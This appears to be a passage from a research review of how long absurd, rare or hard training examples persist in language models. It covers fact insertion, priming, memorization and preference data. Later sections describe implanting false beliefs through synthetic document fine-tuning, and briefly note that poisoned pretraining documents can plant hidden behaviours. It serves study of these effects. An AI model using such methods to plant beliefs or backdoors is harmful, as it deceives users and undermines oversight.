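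The texts also fit their categories imperfectly. One ordinary text calls a planet "epistemically" smaller than another, which makes no sense, and a different one mentions a "marine multiverse". Most of the ordinary texts are better described as neutral than as congruent. In one, insurance brokers drift off to sleep during a symphony, which contradicts nothing, but no model would have predicted it. According to the SLIMM theory of human memory, people remember neutral events worst. A stricter comparison would use text that is highly predictable for the model, such as a plain statement that mammals evolved on Earth.

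The absurd facts have the opposite problem, because parts of them barely mean anything. Mammals arriving from Uranus are easy to imagine, but it is much harder to say what an epistemic colonist is, or a "nebula broker", the starfish's job in the ocean-floor fact. These sentences clearly differ from the scrambled ones in grammar, so the experiment may show that models retain grammatical text better than ungrammatical text, whether or not it makes sense. A fourth version, made of grammatical nonsense, would have helped to test this.

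### How long the facts lasted

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-8B, a pretrained Google model with 8 billion parameters. They used Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, with only two examples in each training step. To insert a fact, they replaced one of the two examples with it, so the fact made up half the data in every step where it appeared. That is a far larger share than a single web page would have in ordinary training.

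The recall score is the share of keywords that the model predicts correctly. Before training, the model predicted none of the keywords in the absurd facts, so later successes must have come from the inserted texts. The score changes less smoothly than perplexity because each fact has only four or five keywords, so a single keyword moves a fact's score by 20 or 25 percentage points.

One set of runs put all 200 wordings at the start of fine-tuning. Another spread them evenly over 5,000 steps, about one every 25 steps. In both, the model still recalled keywords 10,000 steps after the last insertion. The researchers write in their abstract that the facts last for "tens of thousands" of steps, but the runs they describe lasted 10,000 to 15,000. At two examples per step, 10,000 steps is 20,000 examples of later training, which is little by the standards of commercial models.

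Whether the model saw 10, 50 or 200 presentations at the start, it forgot quickly at first, then the forgetting levelled off, and it still knew some of the main keywords 10,000 steps later. When the presentations were spread out, one every 1,200 steps was enough for the model to reach perfect recall. Perplexity dropped at each presentation and mostly stayed down until the next, so the model retained information from a single exposure for more than a thousand updates.

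When the researchers inserted the ordinary and scrambled texts instead, the model forgot both much faster. They concluded that text persists longest when it is somewhere between fully consistent with what the model has already learned and completely random. They compared this with the Wundt curve, a proposal from psychology that learning is best when novelty is moderate.

Absurd facts also lasted a long time in PaLM models from 128 million to 24 billion parameters, in the small open model Gemma-2B, in fine-tuning on two other datasets (Flan and SuperGLUE), and in a 1-billion-parameter PaLM trained with up to 32 examples per step. But these tests covered only absurd facts. The comparison with ordinary and scrambled text comes from PaLM-8B, so the evidence that absurd facts last longer than either is limited to five facts in one model that is now several generations old.

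### A head start for the absurd facts

Sun and colleagues describe the absurd facts as the "easiest to inject" as well as the most enduring. If so, the model may have retained them best mainly because it learned them more strongly to begin with. The experiment equalized the number of presentations but not the strength of initial learning, so it can't show whether absurdity slows forgetting.

The ease of learning is puzzling because Clemente and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned contradicting facts more slowly than new ones. Each of their contradictions replaced a specific answer that the model had recently learned, but only some of the keywords in the absurd facts replace a specific answer. "Uranus" has an obvious rival in "Earth", but nothing in particular should follow "becoming the new", so "epistemic" is merely unexpected there. A model can learn such a word without first unlearning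 another. Splitting the false-facts experiment's existing results by whether each of the 24 keywords has a strong rival would show which group produces the long-lasting recall.

Scoring only keywords is also doubtful because a model that produces "toilet" at the right point may have retained the word without the claim, as people sometimes do with impossible sentence endings. This problem doesn't arise for scrambled text, which makes no claim. A fairer test of the absurd version would ask questions that depend on its meaning, such as whether the ancestors of dogs ever lived on another planet.

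### Why the memory might survive

To look for an explanation, Sun and colleagues recorded how much each parameter changed during training on an absurd fact, then cancelled some of the changes. Cancelling the smallest 90% left the memory in place, while cancelling the largest 20% erased it, so the memory depended on a small share of the parameters.

They also compared the directions of the parameter changes caused by the fact and by Alpaca. Each set of changes can be treated as a vector, a long list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two successive blocks of ten presentations of the same fact changed the parameters in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.88. The cosine between the changes caused by the fact and those caused by Alpaca was 0.003.

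Suppose that learning the fact moves the parameters by 1 unit and later training moves them by 10 (invented figures). With a cosine of 0.003 between the two directions, the later training moves them only 10 × 0.003 = 0.03 units along the direction of the fact. This barely disturbs the change made by learning the fact, so the model can retain it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the model did forget quickly at first. A network's parameters also interact, so a perpendicular change can still alter what the earlier changes do.

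Almost any two unrelated tasks will have a near-zero cosine, because two random directions in a space of eight billion dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.00001. The researchers report the cosine only for the absurd facts, but the ordinary and scrambled texts presumably had a near-zero cosine with Alpaca too, and the model still forgot them. The measurements help explain how a fact can last, but not why the absurd facts lasted longer than the others.

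Clemente and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that learning contradictions leaves unrelated knowledge intact. They trained GPT-2 on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 more, and then on statements contradicting some of the second group. They then tested it on the first 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions. Adding new, compatible facts left accuracy at about 93%. Contradicting as few as 10 to 100 facts reduced it to below 60%, even when changes were restricted to rarely used neurons. The DeepMind team checked performance on the fine-tuning task but did not track old, unrelated facts in this way, so the two results can both be right.

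### Erasing the fact

Sun and colleagues used the same observations to develop a way to remove an absurd fact planted in the training data. Every 500 steps, they compared the parameters with their values 500 steps earlier, kept the largest 15% of the changes and reversed the rest. At the end of training, they applied the same filter to the total change. Keyword recall fell almost to zero, while the model learned the main task about as well as before. The method worked whether the fact appeared once every 800 steps or roughly once every 30.

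This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the fact depends on the largest changes, probably because the two tests rank different things. The first ranked only the changes made by the fact. The second ranked all the changes from 500 steps of training, most of which came from Alpaca, and a change that is large for the fact can be small compared with the changes from Alpaca.

A later result fits this explanation. In their 2025 follow-up, Sun and colleagues again kept only the largest 15% of changes, but this time the memory survived. They had inserted the text in each of 20 consecutive steps and filtered the changes only after the last, so the text accounted for much more of the total change. A developer using the method to clean a model would therefore need the planted text to be rare among the steps before each filtering.

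Both results suggest that durability depends on the training procedure as well as the example. The absurd fact survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, but a small change to the procedure removed it.

### How far an absurd fact spreads

After learning that mammals arrived 79 million years ago, the model also began to use "79" for how fast mammals run, how far they travelled and how much DNA they have. Sun and colleagues call this priming, a psychology term for one experience influencing the response to a related one soon after. The 2024 experiment tested for priming with three prompts, and the ordinary and scrambled texts caused much less of it than the absurd text.

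Sun and colleagues' 2025 follow-up was mainly about priming. They used 12 keywords from four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. For each keyword, they assembled ten texts in each of 11 categories, 1,320 in total, most of them written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The categories include true facts, dull stories, exaggerations, fantasies, outright falsehoods and stories with their words shuffled. Every text ends with its keyword. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on each text, inserting it in 20 to 40 consecutive steps, and repeated all 1,320 runs under ten conditions with versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama.

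Their priming score is the measure of spread mentioned in the first section, with P as the probability of the keyword:

priming score = average over prompts of [ P after training (keyword, given the prompt) ÷ P before training (keyword, given the prompt) ]

For example, suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 after a prompt about the colour of sand, and from 0.001 to 0.01 after one about polluted water (invented figures). The ratios are 200 and 10, so the score, their average, is 105. The sand prompt contributes most of that score because the keyword started out rarer there.

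The best predictor of the score was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its context before training. It predicted the score better than the text's length, its readability or the model's loss on the whole text. Texts caused a good deal of priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was above.

Comparing texts that share a keyword mostly removes the built-in bias of such ratios towards surprising examples. All 110 "vermilion" texts use the same test prompts, so "vermilion" has the same starting probability in each. The texts differ in how surprising the word was in the text itself, and the relationship appeared separately for each of the 12 keywords.

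The relationship appeared after only three presentations of a text, even when the model saw the text just once every 20 steps. Training on two texts with different themes at once did not weaken the priming from either. When the researchers put a text in the prompt instead of training on it, the relationship was much weaker, so priming seems to come mostly from changes to the parameters.

Priming is a poor analogy for acquiring a value, though. It was much weaker when the prompts came from a different theme, and it carries over only a word. A model that calls sand vermilion because of a text about joy has learned nothing more about joy. If the first section's story about the accounts spread this way, the model might start mentioning accounts in odd places without becoming any more honest.

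*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar limit. Training a model on even a few facts completely unknown to it caused errors on other tasks, and the errors spread more between contexts with similar wording than between contexts with related meaning. Honesty would need to spread through meaning, so that a model trained to be honest about accounts would also be honest about a mistranslated dosage, where the words have little in common but the moral problem is the same.

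### Spreading the surprise over several words

A correlation between surprise and priming could have some other cause, so Sun and colleagues reduced the surprise while keeping the content, a method they call "stepping stones". Their rewrite of the vermilion banana text first describes the banana as bright red-orange instead of the usual yellow, and only then names the colour. This makes the word "vermilion" less surprising when the model reaches it.

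The total surprise does not have to fall. Suppose "vermilion" has a probability of 0.0001 in the original, which is a surprise of 9.2. If "red-orange" comes before it in the rewriting and each word has a probability of 0.01, the total surprise is still 4.6 + 4.6 = 9.2, but neither word is below the threshold of 0.001.

The researchers rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorized the original texts. Because the researchers had chosen the most extreme cases, some decline was likely on a second measurement however they changed the texts. The comparison with other rewrites is better evidence for the method than the 75% drop, because plain rewordings and texts that spelled out the claim's consequences both reduced priming less.

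This test could miss some priming because its score counts only the original keyword. If the surprise moved from "vermilion" to "red-orange", some of the priming may have moved with it, and the model might now describe sand as red-orange. Sun and colleagues suggest that future work should count synonyms and related terms, which would help show whether this happened.

If the result holds up, it complicates teaching values through surprising examples. The rewriting made the absurd claim easier to follow and narrowed its effect, which is an improvement when teaching facts. But a developer who wants an example of honesty to influence behaviour widely might find that introducing it gently also narrows its effect, though no one has shown that word-level priming and the spread of a disposition respond to the same things.

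### Why scrambled text primed less

The two experiments seem to conflict on scrambled text. In the 2025 experiment, low keyword probability predicted priming. A rare word in the middle of scrambled text usually has a very low probability, so such texts should prime strongly. But in the 2024 experiment, they primed less than the absurd facts did.

The 2025 correlation could hold even if scrambled texts were an exception, since they make up only 120 of the 1,320 texts. Sun and colleagues plotted the average priming for every category and keyword, and tested which categories differed. But in their written conclusions they discuss keyword probability and don't claim a peak in the middle of the range. The larger dataset therefore hasn't confirmed the 2024 pattern for priming. It couldn't have confirmed the pattern for persistence, because the researchers tested the models as soon as the insertions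 ended.

The most plausible explanation for the weak priming is that scrambled text teaches the model to produce the keyword in the wrong context. In the absurd version, "79" appears where a number belongs in a sentence about mammals, and the test prompts also call for a number describing mammals. In the scrambled version, it appears between "came" and "toilet", so training makes "79" more likely after "came", which hardly matters for a prompt about how fast mammals run.

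Unlike scrambled texts, absurd texts also lower the probability of a particular competing answer, such as "yellow" for the colour of a banana, and that change could carry over to other questions about colour.

Alternatively, the model may have learned the scrambled texts less well. That would have weakened the priming if memorization and priming were linked in the original PaLM, as they were in PaLM 2. It wouldn't explain much in Llama or Gemma, which showed no such link.

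The 2025 texts would be good for testing these explanations. The researchers made the scrambled texts by shuffling the fantastical ones, so each scrambled text has a readable version with the same words. Someone could pick the pairs in which the keyword was about equally improbable in both versions, train a model on each version to the same level of recall, and compare the priming. If the readable version still primed more, neither surprise nor weak learning could explain the difference.

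### Later tests on newer models

No one seems to have repeated the three-way comparison on a newer model. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters a sequence of 20 invented facts, most of which conflict with common knowledge, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. They included no ordinary or scrambled texts, so they could not look for a peak, but they did test how well schema-violating facts last when the model learns more of them afterward.

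Some models were trained on a single statement of each fact, repeated in two formats. Others were trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and contrasts between the fact and what people normally believe. The models then answered new questions that required them to state the fact or reason with it. After training on all 20 facts, the models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19, and those trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%.

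The varied examples might have helped by strengthening the model's memory of each fact or by making later training less harmful to that memory. To separate the two effects, the researchers taught a model one fact, with or without varied examples, and then ten more facts, again with or without them. The table shows the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

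| How it learned the ten later facts | First fact learned from repeated statements | First fact learned from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Varied examples | 47.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the model retained the first fact depended heavily on the later training, while the way it had learned the fact made no clear difference. O'Neill and colleagues point out that repeating one sentence also changed the parameters more than training on varied examples did, so the size of the later changes, rather than their lack of variety, could explain the result. Either way, whether a fact that violates expectations lasts depends on the training that follows. With 24 training steps per fact, the first of the 20 facts had to survive only 456 further steps, compared with 10,000 in the DeepMind experiment. Later training on Alpaca, which contains a wide mixture of instructions,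 may have been unusually gentle on what the model had already learned.

The two experiments also measured different things. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which a model taught by repetition could no longer answer any question about a fact correctly, and measured the log-probability the model still assigned to a plain statement of that fact. A median of 69% of the increase produced by training remained at the end. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The model apparently still had a trace of the old fact, but questions brought out a newer one.

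Predicting a keyword in a familiar sentence is more like the check on the plain statement than like answering a new question. The model in the 2024 experiment might therefore have passed the recall test on the absurd facts for 10,000 steps without being able to use them for much else.

A model can also fail to recall facts it still stores. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models that learned one set of invented biographical facts and then trained only on another. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then declined more slowly. The models never saw the old facts again, so the knowledge must have survived the collapse. In a pretrained model, recall recovered only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers.

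The ordinary and scrambled texts that PaLM-8B seemed to forget may have left traces that the keyword test missed. A simple way to check would be to retrain the model briefly on each text. If it relearned a "forgotten" text faster than a comparison model that had never seen it, some of the memory had survived, and the gap between absurd and ordinary text would partly reflect how easily the model can retrieve what it learned.

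## Hard, rare and memorized examples

Researchers studied which training examples neural networks forget well before anyone planted absurd facts in a language model. Most of the early work used classifiers, which assign labels to pictures or sentences, so it did not test beliefs or values. It is relevant because examples that break a pattern are usually hard to learn. But mislabelled examples and random noise are also hard to learn, and the usual measures of difficulty do not distinguish them from meaningful exceptions.

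### How researchers measure difficulty

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgetting events, in which a network misclassifies a training example that it classified correctly the last time the example came up. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the images were unforgettable in all five training runs. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, the share was 31.3%. The photos that the network kept forgetting tended to look unusual. When the researchers randomly changed the labels of 20% of the photos, the network forgot those photos most often, and none of them were unforgettable.

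Another of their experiments comes closer to testing durability. The network trained alternately on 5,000 unforgettable photos and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once. It forgot few of the unforgettable photos while training on the forgettable ones, but many of the forgettable photos when training switched back. This seems to count against the hypothesis, since the network retained typical examples better than unusual ones. However, the typical photos, like the polite email in the first section, may have lasted only because the network kept training on similar examples.

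Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition that deals with this problem by comparing training with and without the example:

memorization = P(correct label after training on all the data) − P(correct label after training on all the data except this example)

To take invented figures, a model might have a 0.99 chance of labeling a typical plane correctly if it trained on that photo and a 0.98 chance if it didn't, which gives a score of 0.01. For a plane photographed from an odd angle, the chances might be 0.95 and 0.15, which gives a score of 0.80. The model usually gets the odd plane right only if it trained on that photo.

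Feldman argued that an accurate learner has to memorize rare cases. Photos of birds, for instance, fall into many groups by species, angle and background, and most of these groups are rare. In a dataset of n photos, many groups will appear only once. If such a group makes up about 1/n of all bird photos, memorizing its one example will noticeably improve accuracy on the group. If the group is far rarer than that, memorizing the example gains almost nothing. A learner can't tell these cases apart from the photo alone, so it has to memorize the useless examples along with the useful ones. In one calculation, Feldman took 50,000 examples from 50,000 possible groups, where the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples were the only one from their group, and a learner that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above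 the best achievable.

This long-tail argument explains why a model would retain exceptions, but it doesn't predict for how long. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, proposing that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. This is closer to what a developer wants from an example of honesty, which should help in unusual situations whose features never appeared together in the training data.

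*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) tracked the probability that a model gave the correct label for each example after every pass through the training data. It called the average of these probabilities "confidence" and their standard deviation "variability". Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn examples are low on both, and ambiguous examples have high variability. For instance, an example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 over four passes (invented figures) is ambiguous, with a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of 0.30.

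They then trained new models on selected thirds of several datasets. One was WinoGrande, in which a model must choose which of two people or things belongs in a blank. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | New WinoGrande items | A separately written test |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| A random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| The third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
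| The most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |
| The hardest-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 |

The ambiguous third of the examples, which falls between easy and hard, gave better results than any other third. This resembles the hypothesized peak, but the hardest examples did almost as well, and the gap was no bigger than the variation between runs. The scores also measure accuracy on new problems, not how long the effects of training last.

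The models also needed some easy examples. Training failed on small sets (less than a quarter of the data) of only the most ambiguous items, but worked when the researchers replaced a few of those items with easy ones. Perhaps a model has to learn a rule before it can learn from exceptions.

### An exception and an error with the same loss

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that many hard-to-learn examples were mislabelled. Even WinoGrande, whose makers checked their labels carefully, has some mislabelled examples. One item describes Amy's handwriting as meticulous and Cynthia's as sloppy, but its label names Amy as the careless one.

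Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One training review reads "Brilliant, if you need help falling asleep" and is labeled "negative". Reviews like this are rare, but the label is right. Another reads "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" and is also labeled "negative", which is wrong. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) reported this real error in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, after finding it in SST-2, a standard collection of film reviews.

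If the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.01 for both reviews (an invented figure), each has a loss of 4.6 and produces a correction of 0.99 on the score for "negative". Any rule based on loss will therefore treat them alike. Deleting hard examples would remove both the sarcasm and the error, and repeating them would reinforce both.

Recent attempts at automatic filtering still have this problem. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) reports a manual check of sentences that three methods had all flagged as noise, which found no reason to suspect noise in 38.7% of the English sentences and 33.1% of the French ones. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) applied the maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues to Russian datasets. Hard-to-learn examples made up 1.3% of a dataset about emotions and 18.4% of one about whether one sentence implies another. The second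 task is harder and probably has more labelling errors, but nobody checked the flagged examples by hand, so it is unknown how much each factor contributed to the difference.

Maini and colleagues found that further training can distinguish mislabelled examples from unusual but correctly labelled ones when loss can't. They split a dataset in half and trained a network on one half until it got every example right. Then they trained it on the other half and recorded how long it took to start getting each earlier example permanently wrong. In CIFAR-10 with 10% random labels, this forgetting time identified the mislabelled photos with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measures taken while the network was first learning the examples scored between 0.58 and 0.90. In an artificial dataset, the network forgot mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly, and complex but correctly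 labelled ones not at all, but in real photos, forgetting time had little to do with how rare a photo's subgroup was.

Valid exceptions can outlast errors, roughly as the hypothesis requires. But the wrongly labelled review is a schema-violating example, not nonsense, and a language model trained on the reviews still forgot it within three passes through the second half.

The most likely reason is that the second half contained many enthusiastic reviews labeled "positive", and each of them helped correct the error. The claim that mammals come from Uranus was just as false, but the Alpaca data that followed it presumably contained little about where mammals come from. If this is right, whether later data contradicts an example matters more than how surprising the example was. An example of honesty would then be most likely to lose its effect when later examples reward hiding things.

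### Sequences seen only once

The best evidence that a model can retain hard-to-predict text comes from *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, ICLR 2025). They studied complex sequences that a model had seen only once in pretraining. They measured complexity by compressing each sequence with a standard file-compression program and dividing the compressed length by the original length. They kept only sequences with a ratio above 0.8, meaning the program shortened them by less than a fifth.

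To measure memory, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and let it write the next 64. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn its output into the original. Scores range from 0 for a perfect recitation to about 64 for a completely wrong one. The usual test requires an exact match, so a single wrong token would make a sequence look forgotten.

The researchers tracked sequences seen early in training across steps 10,000 to 43,000 of Pythia-1B, an open model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and across a long stretch of Amber-7B's training. Steady forgetting would have raised the average score, but it showed no upward trend. This alone is weak evidence against forgetting, because the models had never memorized the vast majority of the sequences and so couldn't forget them. Individual sequences provide stronger evidence.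 Some seemed to be forgotten but later came back, although the model hadn't seen them again, and between one saved version and the next, sequences became memorized about as often as they became forgotten.

Duan and colleagues suspected that the missing sequences were still in the parameters. They picked sequences whose recitations needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They added a little random noise to every parameter of the step-10,000 model, repeated this 200 times and kept the best recitation of each sequence. The scores improved until they matched those of the model at step 19,000.

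Taking the best of 200 attempts will make any sequence look better remembered than it is, so the result depends on the controls. Adding noise did not recover sequences that the model had never memorized or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness did not reliably recover the hidden sequences. The model also gave the hidden sequences a much lower loss than the ones it had never memorized, so a developer can detect hidden memories without adding noise.

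This counts against the claim that incoherent material fades quickly, or at least against the idea that a text needs an obvious pattern to last. It also supports the suggestion that PaLM-8B kept hidden traces of the scrambled facts. Text can also leave traces other than recall, since number lists that look meaningless to people can carry traits from one model to another. But text that is hard to compress can be coherent prose full of names and figures, and Duan and colleagues did not test shuffled text.

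The examples that Duan and colleagues published also raise doubt about whether the model was trained on each text only once. One appears to be an automatic chat-room reply telling a user in Spanish where to find help, and another is a website disclaimer. Texts like these appear in many slightly different versions. The researchers used a deduplicated dataset and excluded sequences that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training text, but these steps would have missed paraphrases and shorter matches.

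### Why readable text is easier to memorize

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue that a model's word-for-word memory of a text it saw once is probably an illusion. They examined rare sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could recite. Of these, 54% followed a template, 21% were small variations on other texts, 17% continued a pattern such as a number series, and 8% combined common phrases in a way the prompt made predictable. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a direct test of this idea. Researchers found 1,000 sequences that a model could recite, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained the model without them, yet it could still recite a significant fraction.

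Huang and colleagues also inserted new web texts into the continued pretraining of Pythia models, along with versions of those texts with shuffled tokens. After a single exposure, in a batch of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary text and 5 of a shuffled one. Bigger batches reduced this memorization, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. With 20 or 40 exposures, the models memorized much more, and they memorized longer stretches of the ordinary texts than of the shuffled ones at all but one stage of training.

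Among the texts the models memorized, perplexity fell faster for shuffled text than for ordinary text, as expected from the arithmetic in the first section. However, the models could recite more of the ordinary text.

The explanation seems to be that a model stores only part of a readable text and fills in the gaps with its general ability to write. Huang and colleagues compared smaller models that had memorized texts inserted into their training data with models trained the same way without those texts. The comparison models still correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens. For many of the rest, when the researchers copied internal activity from a model that had memorized the text into one that had never seen it, the second model's own layers produced the right next token. A model can fill in much less of a shuffled text, so it has to store nearly every word separately.

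This explains why scrambled text could leave a weaker memory despite being so surprising. It also fits another of their findings, that models memorize more as they get better at language. But it only explains how well models learn a text, not how slowly they forget it.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied how later training affects text memorized by Pythia models. They compared 32 sequences that the models had memorized after at most five appearances with 32 that had appeared more often. At each saved stage of training, they simulated an update and measured whether it would make a sequence more or less likely. Updates from other data kept making the frequent sequences less likely, so the models apparently needed the repetitions to reverse this effect. On average, the same updates had almost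 no effect on the rare sequences.

This resembles the finding that training on Alpaca moved PaLM's parameters almost at right angles to the changes made by training on an absurd fact. Both findings help explain why a memory survives, but not why it forms. Other data also barely affected the rare sequences that Pythia failed to memorize, so something else must determine whether a sequence is memorized.

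Models probably forget a typical text more easily than the persistent minority that Duan and colleagues found. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. They chose at random how often each text appeared, from never to 256 times. How well the models memorized a text depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the whole dataset, so a password that appeared once was easier to extract from a model trained on less data. In six of the smaller models, they also varied when they inserted the texts. They found that a model can forget inserted text if it stops seeing it, so they recommend putting sensitive data early in training.

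Planted behaviours may follow a different rule from passwords. Studies of poisoned pretraining data have found that a few hundred malicious documents can implant a hidden behaviour, even in larger models trained on more text. They have also found that later training on clean data often weakens the behaviour without removing it.

### Hard examples in preference training

Developers also train models on preferences, using pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a person or another model preferred one. This comes closer to teaching values than training on labels or recitation does. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of the pairs are too hard for the model.

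They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss on a pair is −ln σ(m), where σ converts the margin m into a number between 0 and 1. The margin is positive if training has moved the model towards the preferred response and negative if towards the rejected one. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. To find the hard pairs, they trained a model on half the data and computed its loss on the other half. A pair is therefore hard if training on other pairs moves the model towards the rejected response. Such a pair is something like a schema-violating example, though a wrong label would also make a pair hard.

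Gao and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets of preference pairs, using either all the pairs or only the easiest 50% or 60%. They scored each model by how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. Every model did better without the hard pairs. On the larger dataset, including them lowered the score by an average of 9.4 percentage points. A final comparison also presented the easy pairs in order of difficulty. Mistral-7B scored 28.9%, up from 12.5% with ordinary DPO, and Llama-3-8B scored 25.3%, up from 15.5%.

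Wrong labels don't seem to be the main cause. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not restore performance, though this is a crude test because it also makes the correct labels wrong. A better test used a separate model to find and correct individual labels, and that raised Mistral's score only from 12.5% to 13.1%.

The researchers' explanation is that the hard pairs were beyond the models' abilities. In a test with three sizes of Qwen model, the best results came from using the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and the easiest 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. These results don't show what the models came to value or how long the effects of training lasted. The judge compared general quality, and models trained on the filtered data tended to write longer answers.

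Hard examples had the opposite effect in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), which covers training a translation model to use prescribed terms. The model used the right term 78.7% of the time after training only on easy examples and 89.9% after training on the same number of hard ones. Training on a mixture in which a quarter of the examples were hard gave 71% of that improvement. The gain was largest for translation into Russian, which the terminology data didn't include.

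The difference may be that a translation either contains a prescribed term or doesn't, so the right answer to a hard example is clear once the model sees it. A model that sees which of two essays someone preferred may not know why. If that's the reason, a hard example about honesty should work better when the model can tell what makes the honest choice right. Fewer examples should also be too hard for the largest current models, which are far bigger than any that Gao and colleagues trained.

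## Implanted beliefs from plausible to absurd

In the 2024 false-facts experiment, absurd facts lasted longest. A year later, Slocum and colleagues trained models on false claims ranging from ordinary news to impossible physics, then tested whether the models used the claims, defended them and represented them like real knowledge. Absurd claims, which contradicted basic knowledge, did worst on these tests. Both results can be right, because a model can keep reproducing a statement without relying on it for anything else.

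### How to implant a belief

The method, synthetic document fine-tuning, further trains a model on machine-written documents that treat a claim as true. For each claim, the researchers began with several paragraphs describing a world where it is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, a reader would want to know whether a year on Earth was still the same length.

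A language model then listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long. Documents worked best when they stated the claim directly and agreed with the original description. Attributing them to well-known people and institutions made no difference.

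The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. Each synthetic document opened with a short marker that the model was given as input but not trained to produce. Without the web texts and the marker, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers that had little to do with it.

### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, normally one per model, and sorted them into four grades. The "cutoff" is the date the model's original training data ends.

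| Grade | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voted in 2022 to remove abortion rights from its constitution | Some of the training data |
| Subtle falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
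| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Claims about events after the cutoff don't clearly violate a schema, while the other three grades do, each more than the last. If the hypothesis applied to belief, belief should therefore get stronger towards the bottom of the table. The experiment had no incoherent texts, so it couldn't show a peak.

The grades are rough. The egregious claims include one that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places, but also one that programmers often write an "ignore below" comment in their code, which is easy to imagine. For the events after the cutoff, the researchers picked surprising real events and implanted versions in which they didn't happen, so the original model often favoured the false version before any training. High scores on those claims are therefore weak evidence of what the training achieved.

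### Three parts of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth by three properties. The first is generality, meaning that the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning. One of their claims was that bakers should heat the oven to 450°F for a cake, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether a model used it, they gave three kinds of test:

- In a downstream task, the model might write code for a smart oven.
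- A question about causal implications might cover safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the claim.
- A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation built from several guesses. The model might estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the implanted claim or the truth.

A belief is robust if it survives scrutiny and challenge. The first section described two tests of this, the warning about false training and the four-turn debate. The researchers also showed the model a text asserting the claim and asked what was wrong with it, and they asked a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to think for longer before answering.

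The test for the third property, internal representation, used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a text from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a statement is true. The standard probes were trained on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects. An implanted claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the fact it replaced as false.

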